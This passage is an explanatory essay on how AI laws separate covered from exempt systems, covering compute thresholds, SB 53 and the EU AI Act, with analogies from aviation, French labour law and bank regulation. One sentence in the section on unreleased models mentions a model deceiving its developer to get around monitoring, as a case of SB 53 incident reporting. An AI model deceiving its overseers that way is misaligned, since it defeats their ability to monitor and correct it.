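# Drawing the line between covered and exempt AI systems in law

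## What a coverage line is and the two ways it can fail

A coverage line is the test in a law that separates the AI systems, models or companies the law covers from those it exempts. Every law that imposes duties concerning AI needs one, because nobody can obey or enforce a duty without knowing who owes it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, offers a good example of a coverage line. The legislature's digest, in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), sets out the main duties. Certain AI developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The statute's definitions, reproduced by Counsel Stack, reserve "catastrophic" for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people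 or does more than $1 billion of damage.

These duties apply to "large frontier developers". To qualify, a company must have trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that meets only the first condition is a "frontier developer" and has fewer duties, including a ban on silencing whistleblowers. A developer whose models all stay at or below 10^26 operations has no duties under these rules, however capable its models are.

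The operations in that definition are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. Developers train a model by running large amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers a little each time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, whereas a chip's speed is the number of steps it performs per second. A chip that performed a thousand trillion steps a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 10,000 such chips working together would need just under four months. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other material modification. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes how larger training runs had been producing more capable models, and how many capabilities, such as automated hacking, can be used for harm as well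 as good. Lawmakers took an interest in training compute for this reason.

In ordinary speech, the frontier means the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, released or not. SB 53 defines "frontier model" differently, as any foundation model above 10^26 operations. The two meanings match only while the most capable models are also the ones above that threshold. In case they diverge, the act requires the California Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, so that it still "applies to foundation models at the frontier". The department can only make recommendations to the legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) includes which companies the policy should reach among the design choices California faces as it puts the law into practice.

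### Errors, rules and standards

A coverage line can fail in two ways. It is over-inclusive if it covers systems that do not pose the risk the law is aimed at, and under-inclusive if it exempts systems that do. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, shows how a single definition can be both. A law for every system able to achieve goals in the world would cover game-playing programs. It would also exempt a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal, even though one would very much want the law to cover it.

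Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that over-inclusion is a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. It also blurs the distinction the law was meant to draw. Under-inclusion leaves risky systems outside rules meant to cover them. A system may be exempt because it falls outside the line, or a separate clause may exempt something the line would otherwise cover. SB 53, for example, excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

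A legislature could avoid technical definitions and write that its law covers models posing an unreasonable risk. That would be a standard, a test that requires judgement to apply. A bright-line rule is a test fixed in advance, such as a number, that people can apply without judgement. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both to define "dual-use foundation model". The standard covered models that perform at a high level on tasks posing "a serious risk to security", such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons. The bright-line rule was a threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and was meant to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions.

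A developer could check whether it met the number by adding up its computing records. To apply the standard, it had to decide what counts as high performance and serious risk, and another developer could in good faith decide differently. American courts can strike down a law for being too vague. Schuett cites a 1926 Supreme Court ruling that a statute violates due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".

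A training compute threshold is clear because it measures a proxy, or stand-in, for danger. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for the risk lawmakers care about. *Legal Considerations* adds that definitions built on such nested proxies are particularly likely to stop matching their original purpose.

### One hundred invented models

Suppose there are 100 models and 10 of them are dangerous. The figures in this example are invented to show how reducing one kind of error can increase the other.

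One legislature adopts a strict line, a compute threshold so high that only eight models exceed it. Six of the eight are dangerous. A second legislature adopts a loose line, a much lower threshold that 40 models exceed, nine of them dangerous. A third instead has experts examine every model and decide whether it poses an unreasonable risk. The experts are good but make mistakes, and they put 14 models under the law, nine dangerous and five harmless. Checking a developer's compute records costs $1,000 per model, and an expert examination costs $200,000.

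| Test (invented figures) | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models burdened | Cost of applying the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict line | 4 | 2 | $100,000 |
| Loose line | 1 | 31 | $100,000 |
| Case-by-case standard | 1 | 5 | $20 million |

The loose line makes 32 mistakes. The strict line and the standard make six each, but the strict line misses four dangerous models and the standard misses only one. The standard also costs 200 times as much to apply as either line. Whether it is worth the money depends partly on the cost of complying with the law. If compliance costs $1 million per covered model, the loose line imposes $31 million of needless cost on harmless models and the standard imposes $5 million. Adding the cost of the tests brings the totals to $31.1 million for the loose line and $25 million for the standard, and each catches nine dangerous models. The loose line would be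 cheaper if an examination cost more than about $261,000.

By the same calculation, the strict line costs only $2.1 million, but it misses three more of the dangerous models than the standard does. Catching those three costs an extra $22.9 million, or about $7.6 million each. If the law's duties prevent harm, a 1% chance per model of a billion-dollar accident is enough to justify that cost.

A legislature can also require the tests to be applied in sequence. If the experts examine only the 40 models above the loose line, applying the law costs $8.1 million and misses at most two dangerous models. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) favour a similar approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested. They conclude that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as a cheap first filter for deciding who deserves a closer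 look.

The table leaves out timing. Experts can examine a model only once it exists, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, if only to set a budget. It is hard to impose duties about safe training when the test for coverage gives a result only after training. Timing is one part of administrability, which is how easily, early and verifiably people can tell whether a law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to consider when a quantity becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. SB 53 lists much the same considerations in its instructions for the yearly review. Whether outsiders can check the quantity can decide whether a law works at all. The California report cites an earlier AI policy in New York under which regulated firms determined for themselves whether they were in scope, which resulted in "widespread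 null compliance".

### Six things a line can measure

AI laws and proposals have drawn their lines around six kinds of thing.

- Technique: the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act covered software made with any method on an annexed list, which critics from the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), said took in almost all software.
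- Use: Colorado's statute on automated decision-making, in Maldonado's account, attaches to how people use a system and not to how anyone built it.
- Training compute: California, New York and Illinois draw the line for the most capable models at 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25, a tenth of that.
- Measured capability: the EU AI Act also reaches general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which evaluators can assess with benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test tasks.
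- Company size: SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.
- Stage of development: a duty can begin when training starts, when a company puts its own model to work internally, or only when it releases the model to others.

Regulators sometimes count users as well. The EU act's criteria for systemic risk include whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

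All of these lines have problems. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2025) presents the case against both use-based and model-based lines. Use-based rules fall first on the businesses that adopt AI, but they can burden developers too, because raising those businesses' costs can discourage adoption. Models are a poor target for rules because powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend partly on that software and on the computing power used to run them. Because the first objection is about cost and the second is about accuracy, a legislature could accept both and still have to choose between the two kinds of line.

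Most laws combine several tests, and it matters a good deal whether they join them with "or" or "and". SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used each in turn. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it used more than 10^26 operations *or* could reasonably be expected to perform as well as such a model did in 2024. The second test guarded against under-inclusion once developers could build equally capable models with less compute. The final version dropped that test and required a newly trained model to exceed 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which guarded against over-inclusion once computing became cheap. SB 53's revenue condition narrows the law in the same way.

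### Three ways the frontier ends up exempt

For a law aimed at catastrophic risk from the most capable models, the worst form of under-inclusion is failing to cover those models. This can happen in three ways.

One way a line based on training compute can fail is that compute becomes an outdated proxy for capability. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. A model below the line can then match or beat models above it. This had happened by December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations.

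The same fixed threshold also becomes over-inclusive as more models cross it. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the Biden order adopted it in 2023. Maldonado reports that Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would reduce the number of covered models, but it would also exempt more of the capable models that need little compute.

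A law can also fail to cover the most advanced models if they are at a stage or in a place that it exempts. A company's newest model is often unreleased. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the third party receives it mainly to develop or evaluate it. Duties that begin with deployment therefore don't apply to a model that only the company's own staff and testers can use. Other parts of SB 53 partly make up for this. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run of the required size, and the summaries that large developers send to the state specifically concern internal use. But a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts as a reportable incident only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

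Finally, an exemption for narrow uses can leave a capable model uncovered. A law might regulate AI in hiring but exempt tools that merely sort documents. Its drafters probably pictured a small program that could do nothing else. A company can now build the same sorting tool on a general-purpose model that could also rank the applicants or write malicious code, and the tool still qualifies because the exemption depends on what the product is for. The EU act limits this problem by drawing a separate line around general-purpose models, so an exemption for the finished product does not by itself exempt the developer of the model inside it. The act's text, as reproduced by Aspen Digital, defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

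## Bright lines before AI: why regulators prefer them and what they cost

Regulators were choosing between numerical cutoffs and case-by-case judgement long before there were laws about AI. In 1959 American aviation regulators barred pilots from flying commercial airliners after their sixtieth birthday. They used age as a proxy for the risk of accidents, just as AI laws use training compute as a proxy. Age was an imperfect proxy, because some pilots of 62 are safer than some pilots of 45.

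Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), uses the case to compare three wordings of the same policy:

- Nobody may fly a commercial airliner after turning 60.
- Nobody may fly one if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly one if they fall into a disqualifying category in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

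He judges the wordings by three qualities. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning among the people who must follow it, accessible if those people can apply it to real situations without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted. The birthday rule is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some fly who should stop. "Unreasonable risk" is close to what the policymaker had in mind, but two examiners could read it quite differently. The tables are objective and might sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use.

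Adding exceptions doesn't solve the problem. A regulator who lets especially fit pilots keep flying past 60 has to define "fit", and every definition has one of the same defects. "Reasonably healthy" is vague. Diver's mock alternative, being able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, is clear but has little to do with the ability to fly a plane.

A compute threshold is the AI equivalent of the birthday rule. It does well on the first two qualities, which California's written criteria for a workable definition also emphasise, but is weak on congruence.

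Frederick Schauer, a philosopher of law, explains in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why better drafting cannot entirely stop a rule from covering too much and too little. A restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy diners. The ban covers too much because some dogs annoy nobody, and too little because plenty of other things annoy diners. The manager could admit every quiet dog and eject every noisy customer, but would then be applying the purpose of the ban and ignoring the ban itself. A rule makes a difference only if people follow it in some cases where its purpose would call for a different result, so some over-inclusion and under-inclusion is unavoidable.

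Standards also produce errors because, as Diver points out, vague wording is easy to misinterpret. A lawmaker who replaces a standard with a number may therefore just trade mistakes in applying the law for mistakes in writing it.

### When a rule pays for itself

How many errors a lawmaker should tolerate depends partly on what it costs to avoid them. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) treated the precision of a law as an economic choice, and Diver adapted its classification of the costs. Precision affects how many people comply, how often the law produces the wrong result, and how much the law costs to write and apply. Precise wording usually costs less to apply but more to write, because lawmakers need more information and have a specific number to disagree about.

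Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards mainly by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. That decision is made only once for a rule, but may have to be made again in every case under a standard.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 each time. For n cases, the rule costs 100 + n and the standard costs 20 + 5n, so the totals are equal at 20 cases.

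| Number of cases | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 45 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 200 | 520 |

The rule is the better choice only when it will be applied to more than 20 cases. Police and drivers apply a speed limit millions of times, far more than that. A rule covering the most capable AI models might not be applied often enough, because few companies train them.

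If a regulator decides once a year whether the law covers each of eight developers, the rule costs 108 in the first year and the standard 60. Their total costs are equal after two and a half years, provided the rule is still a good one by then. If the technology changes so fast that lawmakers must rewrite the rule every two years, each version is used for only 16 decisions and costs 116, against 100 for a standard that officials can reinterpret as the technology changes.

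But that calculation probably understates the number of cases. If the law applies model by model, and each of the eight developers trains four models a year, the rule becomes cheaper than the standard within eight months. Kaplow also counts the cost to people who need to interpret the law when deciding how to act, most of whom never come before a regulator. If two hundred start-ups wanted to know whether an AI law covered them, nearly all could see immediately that a compute threshold exempted them, whereas each might need a lawyer to interpret a standard such as "unreasonable risk".

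Errors also change the result. If the rule's errors cost e more per case than the standard's, the rule is cheaper only when (4 − e)n is greater than 80. When e is 2, the break-even point doubles to 40 cases. When e is 4 or more, the rule is never cheaper, however many cases there are. A law aimed at catastrophes could easily be in that position, since missing one dangerous model might cost more than all the administrative savings combined.

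Kaplow also assumes that rules are expensive to write because lawmakers must find out what the right content is. But once the Biden order had set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, any legislature could copy the figure at almost no cost. If writing the rule costs 20 instead of 100, it costs less than the standard from the first case. But a legislature that saves the 80 by not checking whether the number is right should expect a higher e.

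Kaplow also distinguishes when lawmakers settle a law's content from how complex the law is, two things people often confuse. Diver's tables for pilots are a rule because lawmakers settle their content in advance, but they are far more complex than the birthday test. Much of the over-inclusion and under-inclusion that critics attribute to rules comes from comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. A legislature that thinks compute is too crude a measure could write a rule that uses several measurements and still tell developers in advance what the law covers.

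### Which arguments for rules survive

Several of the traditional arguments for rules depend on a large volume of cases or staff. Diver found that agencies with crowded dockets tend to write the clearest rules. Among four agencies whose penalties he studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the largest caseload and the most transparent penalty standard. Clear rules also help an agency control large numbers of inspectors in the field. A regulator dealing with a dozen AI developers has neither problem. Diver expects lawmakers to care more about congruence, or how well a rule fits its purpose, when cases are rare and the stakes in each are high, as in licensing a bank. Frontier AI fits that description well.

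He also expects clear rules where people can easily hide a violation, such as carrying hazardous chemicals unsafely or catching too many fish. Companies train AI models in private, so this argument applies to them even though there are few of them.

Advance notice is valuable however many developers there are. A company about to spend heavily on a training run needs to know which duties will follow. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily work out what it requires. The largest developers can afford lawyers to interpret a standard, so advance notice may help smaller firms and individuals most, such as an employee wondering whether a whistleblower law applies to their employer. Frequent amendments reduce this benefit, because a company cannot plan a two-year project around a line that may move next year.

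The argument about official discretion also applies, in a different form. The usual worry is that hundreds of inspectors will treat similar cases differently. When there are only a handful of AI companies, officials know each one, and finding that a model poses an unreasonable risk amounts to a decision about a particular company. An official could use that power to reward a friend or punish a critic. A number fixed in advance makes such abuse harder, though whoever chooses the number can look up which companies are above it.

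Bright-line rules protect against lobbying less than they first appear to. A fixed threshold stops companies from arguing case by case about which models exceed it, but they can still lobby over where it is set and who deserves an exception. Diver predicts that defenders of the birthday rule will constantly have to fight off demands for changes, and may eventually give in to some. Handling waiver requests then takes up much of the effort the rule was supposed to save. Still, a public vote on a threshold is easier for outsiders to follow than a series of private meetings about individual models.

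A number is easy to verify only if the person checking can see what it counts. In France, companies had a motive to report a low number, and few outsiders could correct them.

### French companies with 49 employees

In the years economists have studied most closely, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to create a works council and a health and safety committee and send the Labour Ministry detailed information about its staff, among other duties. French tax records for 2000 show far fewer manufacturers with exactly 50 employees than with 49, and there was no similar drop in the United States.

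Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used that bulge to estimate the cost of the duties. The number of firms normally falls with size according to a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. French data from 1995 to 2007 showed more firms just under 50 employees than the line predicts and fewer just over, and among larger firms the line resumed at a lower level. The bulge and the gap reveal how many firms stayed under 50. The lower line suggests that firms well above 50 were also smaller than they would otherwise have been, as one would expect if the duties made every worker more expensive.

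To estimate a cost from these departures, the economists modelled how each manager chooses a firm's size. A manager of ability α who employs n people produces αf(n), and each additional worker adds less output than the one before. If the wage is w, profit is αf(n) − wn for a firm of up to 49 people. For a larger firm it is αf(n) − τwn − F, where τ raises the cost of every worker and F is a fixed cost of having 50 or more. The manager compares the highest profit available on each side of the threshold and picks the larger.

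Small costs can have large effects in this model. In one illustration, the duties add 1% to the wage bill plus a fixed cost equal to 7% of one worker's wage, and no manager chooses to employ between 50 and 59 people. At unchanged wages, the same formula implies that a manager who would otherwise have employed 61 people does equally well by employing 49 or 60. This is because a firm loses little profit by being somewhat smaller than its ideal size, whereas crossing the line raises the cost of everyone it employs.

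Garicano and colleagues fitted the model to the real distribution and estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The total cost came to 3.4% of GDP, but it would have been 1.3% if wages could fall freely, because lower wages would have kept more people in work. Workers lost most, while small firms gained because they paid lower wages and did not have the duties.

A later study, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu's *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), disputes the evidence behind these figures. The tax records contain whatever headcount the employer declares. When the three researchers counted employees again using social security data, which employers submit for each worker and cannot easily falsify, the peak at 49 disappeared. Many firms had apparently grown past 50 and reported a smaller number.

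The law made it easy for firms to under-report their headcount. It counted permanent full-time staff in full and part-time and temporary workers in proportion to the time they worked, and it left out apprentices and some others. An exact calculation therefore required details of every contract, which neither workers nor a union that did not yet have representatives in the firm could get. Employers did not have to submit their calculation, and in practice they faced no penalty for declaring too few people. Whether a firm actually had a works council and a profit-sharing scheme depended on the size it had declared to the tax authorities, not its measured size, even though the tax headcount was legally the wrong measure for both duties.

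If firms are under-reporting their size, they can keep growing and avoid the duties, so the cost may be well below 3.4% of GDP, which Askenazy and colleagues put at 92 billion euros in 2019. Garicano and colleagues considered evasion and concluded that their results held, but their estimate relies on the shape of a distribution that looks quite different in the better data. It is safer to treat 3.4% as an upper estimate than as an established cost.

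Both studies show employers reacting to the 50-employee threshold, but they differ on whether employers hired fewer people or only reported fewer. Underreporting is worse for a regulator because many firms escape a law that should cover them, whereas a threshold that discourages growth still separates firms as intended. AI developers likewise keep the records of their own training compute, so a law that relies on a count of operations needs some way to check it, such as access to those records and a penalty for getting the figure wrong.

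### The bank threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

American banking law provides an example of lawmakers moving a line. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress placed banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter federal supervision. It raised the main threshold to $250 billion in 2018, reasoning that medium-sized banks did not threaten the financial system as the largest ones did. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could still impose stricter standards on banks with more than $100 billion. In 2019 it chose lighter requirements for most of them.

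Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, was below the new line and far above the old one. It failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates reduced the value of its long-term bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The government then guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading, so officials treated the bank as systemic even though it fell below the main threshold.

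Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The first cause it listed was the failure of the bank's directors and managers to manage their risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they did find. In the preface, Barr says he also asked his staff to look in particular at the rules for fast-growing firms.

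The lighter regime that followed the change of threshold had reduced Silicon Valley Bank's requirements for capital, which absorbs losses, and for liquidity, the cash and easily sold assets that a bank uses to repay depositors. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

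Barr's review also blamed less assertive policing of banks, along with the 2019 rules, for letting problems grow until it was too late (KQED, 2023). In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog found such conclusions the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous. It is much easier to show that a capital requirement fell than that supervisors became timid because of a new policy.

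American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* accepts the review's criticism of managers and supervisors, but names inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises as the third major cause, instead of the 2018 reform. Barr was hardly neutral, since he was judging rules that his predecessor, Randal Quarles, had overseen. But the review was also hard on the Fed's own supervisors, which suggests it was not written only to protect the institution.

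Raising the line seems to have removed some protection, though nobody can show that the protection would have been enough. Changes in interest rates mattered, but stricter liquidity rules exist partly so that banks can survive them. Separately, supervisors had authority over Silicon Valley Bank and knew about some of its weaknesses, but did not act strongly enough. A coverage line can make a regulator responsible for a company, but it does not ensure that the regulator supervises the company well.

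The case also bears on how lawmakers should update AI thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for California, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want lawmakers to be able to change both the number and the metric. The banking reform changed only the number and kept total assets as the main test, although a bank's danger also depends on what it owns and how quickly its depositors can withdraw their money. Raising a compute threshold would likewise not make compute a better guide to danger.

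### Cliffs and phased duties

The French firms were responding to a cliff, a threshold at which a company's duties jump. A developer that trains a model with 0.99 × 10^26 operations might have no duties, while one that uses 1.01 × 10^26 has to publish a safety framework and report incidents. The two training runs differ by 2%, and their risks probably don't differ by much more.

Adam Kolber, a law professor, described the general problem in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). A law is smooth if a gradual change in the input, such as a company's size or a person's blame, produces a gradual change in the legal result, and bumpy if it sometimes has no effect and sometimes a dramatic one. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) compares a smooth relationship to a dimmer switch. A bumpy one would be like an ordinary light switch.

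He also warns against confusing this with the choice between rules and standards. An income tax that rises gradually with earnings is a smooth rule, while negligence law is a standard that can be very bumpy. A driver who is barely careful enough pays nothing, but one who is slightly less careful may owe the full cost of an accident. Replacing a compute threshold with "unreasonable risk" would therefore keep the sudden jump in obligations if every duty still began at once, and would make it harder to tell where that jump occurs.

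Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, argue that uncertainty about a simple standard can help by smoothing out its discontinuities. Suppose full compliance costs $10 million. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that an official will find its model covered, its expected cost is $2 million. For a somewhat riskier model, the chance might be 60% and the expected cost $6 million. The incentive then rises with the risk, even though the legal duty is all or nothing. But the smoothing works only because developers don't know whether the law applies to them, so it sacrifices the advance notice that makes rules attractive.

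A legislature can reduce a cliff more openly by making duties increase with size. SB 53 does this to a limited extent, since a frontier developer with modest revenue has fewer duties than a large one. A law could go further and require basic disclosure at a low threshold, a safety framework at a higher one and outside audits at the highest.

Smaller steps reduce the incentive to stay below each line, but less than proportionally. In the French study's illustration, output grows with the square root of the number of workers. If crossing a line at N workers imposes only a fixed cost of F wages, the smallest firm worth running above it has (√N + √F)² workers. With N at 49 and F at 0.64, that is about 61. Cutting the cost to a quarter, 0.16, lowers that size to about 55, so the range of sizes that firms avoid only halves. A legislature that replaces one large step with four small ones should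 still expect some companies to gather below each of them, and it must police four lines instead of one.

Some duties can increase gradually from the threshold. A regulator could charge developers a fee for each operation above it, so that the developer of a model just over the line would owe almost nothing. Audit hours could rise with size in the same way. Other duties cannot be scaled like this, because a developer either reports a serious incident or does not, and a partial security system may be useless against a thief. For these duties, a legislature has to choose a threshold and accept that obligations will jump there.

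Duties can also phase in over time. For most of the period from 2002 to 2015, the main duties applied to a French firm only after it had employed 50 or more people for at least 12 months within three years, and the firm then had another 12 months to comply. A firm that briefly took on extra staff did not have to create a works council. The PACTE law of 2019 softened the thresholds further, and its supporters cited the cost estimates that Askenazy and colleagues later questioned.

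Delaying duties after a company crosses a threshold works better when the threshold depends on a stable fact about the company, such as its headcount or revenue, than when it depends on an AI model. Under the French timetable, a company could train a model, release it and replace it with a better one before any duty began. A law meant to spare growing developers a sudden burden could delay the expensive duties, such as annual audits, but still require developers to report serious incidents as soon as they cross the threshold.

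## 2018 to 2022: defining AI and listing its risky uses

Before lawmakers used counts of computing operations to decide which AI systems a law covered, they tried to do so with verbal definitions. In a 2018 defence act, the US Congress gave five alternative definitions of artificial intelligence, which Schuett reproduces. One covers any machine or program that works with little human supervision in "varying and unpredictable circumstances", which arguably includes a household thermostat.

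People use the term "AI" for programs that play games, write text, create fake videos, predict the structure of proteins and diagnose eye diseases. These programs pose such different risks that a single definition covering all of them would almost certainly be over-inclusive. The term's meaning also changes over time. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". Many definitions compare machines with human intelligence, but experts cannot agree on how to define that either. Others replace "intelligence" with "goals", which are just as hard to define.

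Schuett drew on European and American law to derive six requirements for a legal definition. It should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable, and flexible enough to cope with technical progress. A definition is practicable if people can apply it using information they normally have. He rated existing definitions of AI against these requirements, and then definitions of particular applications, such as facial recognition.

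| Requirement | Definitions of AI | Definitions of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fail | Meet |
| Not under-inclusive | Fail | Fail |
| Precise | Fail | Meet |
| Understandable | Debatable | Meet |
| Practicable | Debatable | Meet |
| Flexible | Meet | Debatable |

Schuett admits that the ratings are subjective. He concludes that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to define a law's scope. Instead, they should start from the risk they want to reduce and define the scope by some combination of the techniques, applications and capabilities that cause it. His example is a law for facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built with supervised learning, which means training on examples labeled with the right answers. Each extra condition helps exclude systems the law doesn't need to cover, but it also gives companies another way to avoid the law. In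 this example, a vendor could do so by changing how it trains the system.

One objection is that courts interpret vague words all the time. Schuett replies that "AI" is vaguer than most, and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem.

### Regulating conduct instead of machines

In *You Might Be a Robot*, legal scholars Casey and Lemley (2020) doubt that a right definition exists, arguing that even careful definitions of robots and AI may soon be too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. They warn that California defined "bot" so broadly that a person with a smartphone might count as one. In *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke*, Kominers (2019) repeats another of their examples, that many refrigerators are technically "federal interest computers" under a 1980s cybersecurity statute.

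Casey and Lemley's main advice is to "regulate verbs, not nouns". Kominers illustrates it with a 2016 law against software that buys up concert tickets for resale. Congress restricted bypassing ticketing websites' security checks, so it never had to define a ticket bot. If a law must separate robots from other things, Casey and Lemley want courts to decide case by case, using functional criteria. If a written definition is necessary, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

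This works well when a law forbids an observable act. It works less well when the law requires precautions before any harm occurs, such as testing a product before sale, because a court's ruling after an accident comes too late. Such a law still has to define the product being sold.

Their warning about nouns has held up, though. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) examines two American bills about the security risks of foreign robots. One covers "humanoid" robots but leaves it unclear whether a robot with two arms and wheels qualifies. The other covers robots that move on two or four limbs, which excludes wheeled and six-legged robots. A spy could steal data through any of these machines.

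### How the EU rewrote its definition

The European Commission wanted companies to take precautions before selling AI systems, so it had to define the term. Its April 2021 proposal for an AI Act defined an AI system as software that was developed with a technique listed in an annex and that generated outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

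The European Commission's list, headed *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three groups. The first was machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data. The second was logic- and knowledge-based methods, including expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. The third was "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". An ice cream shop that predicted next week's sales by drawing a straight line through last summer's would have used a statistical approach. The third group is why the critics from Deggendorf said the proposal covered almost all software.

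Schuett, who revised his 2019 paper after the proposal came out, thought this mattered less than it seemed. He called the term "AI" in the proposal an "empty shell", because the heavy duties applied only to systems whose use was also on a separate list of high-risk uses. The ice cream shop counted as an AI user but had almost no duties.

For systems with a listed use, however, the definition determined whether the law's duties applied. A recruiter that scored applicants with a simple statistical formula would have had the same duties as one whose software had learned from thousands of past hires. Schuett thought these posed different risks and wanted the law to distinguish between techniques. Treating them alike is also reasonable, because a simple formula can discriminate too, and an applicant it unfairly rejects still loses the job.

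National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, wanted a narrower definition. Slovenia chaired the negotiations in late 2021. Its progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021), describes a draft that counted a system as AI only if it worked out how to achieve its objectives "by learning, reasoning or modelling". This requirement was meant to exclude traditional software.

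The final act of 2024 defines AI without listing techniques. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The wording resembles a 2019 definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the EU's lawmakers wanted to stay close to international work.

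Most parts of this definition exclude very little. All software runs on a machine. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system is autonomous enough if it produces an output that no person controlled or exactly specified, even if a person typed in the input. The word "may" makes adaptation optional, and objectives can be explicit or implicit. Inference is therefore almost the only part of the definition that separates AI from other software.

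The act's explanation of inference, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*, appears to contradict itself. It includes methods that reason from knowledge people have encoded, but excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". An expert system reasons from encoded knowledge, yet that knowledge consists largely of rules that people have written.

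### Three borderline systems

The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025 to settle such questions, and formally adopted them in July. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Three simple systems show how much the guidelines help.

A linear regression predicts a quantity with a formula such as y = a + bx, where a computer chooses a and b to fit past data as closely as possible. Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no event in the same way. Suppose a bank takes 50,000 old loans, marks which borrowers defaulted, and fits a logistic regression to predict whether new applicants will default.

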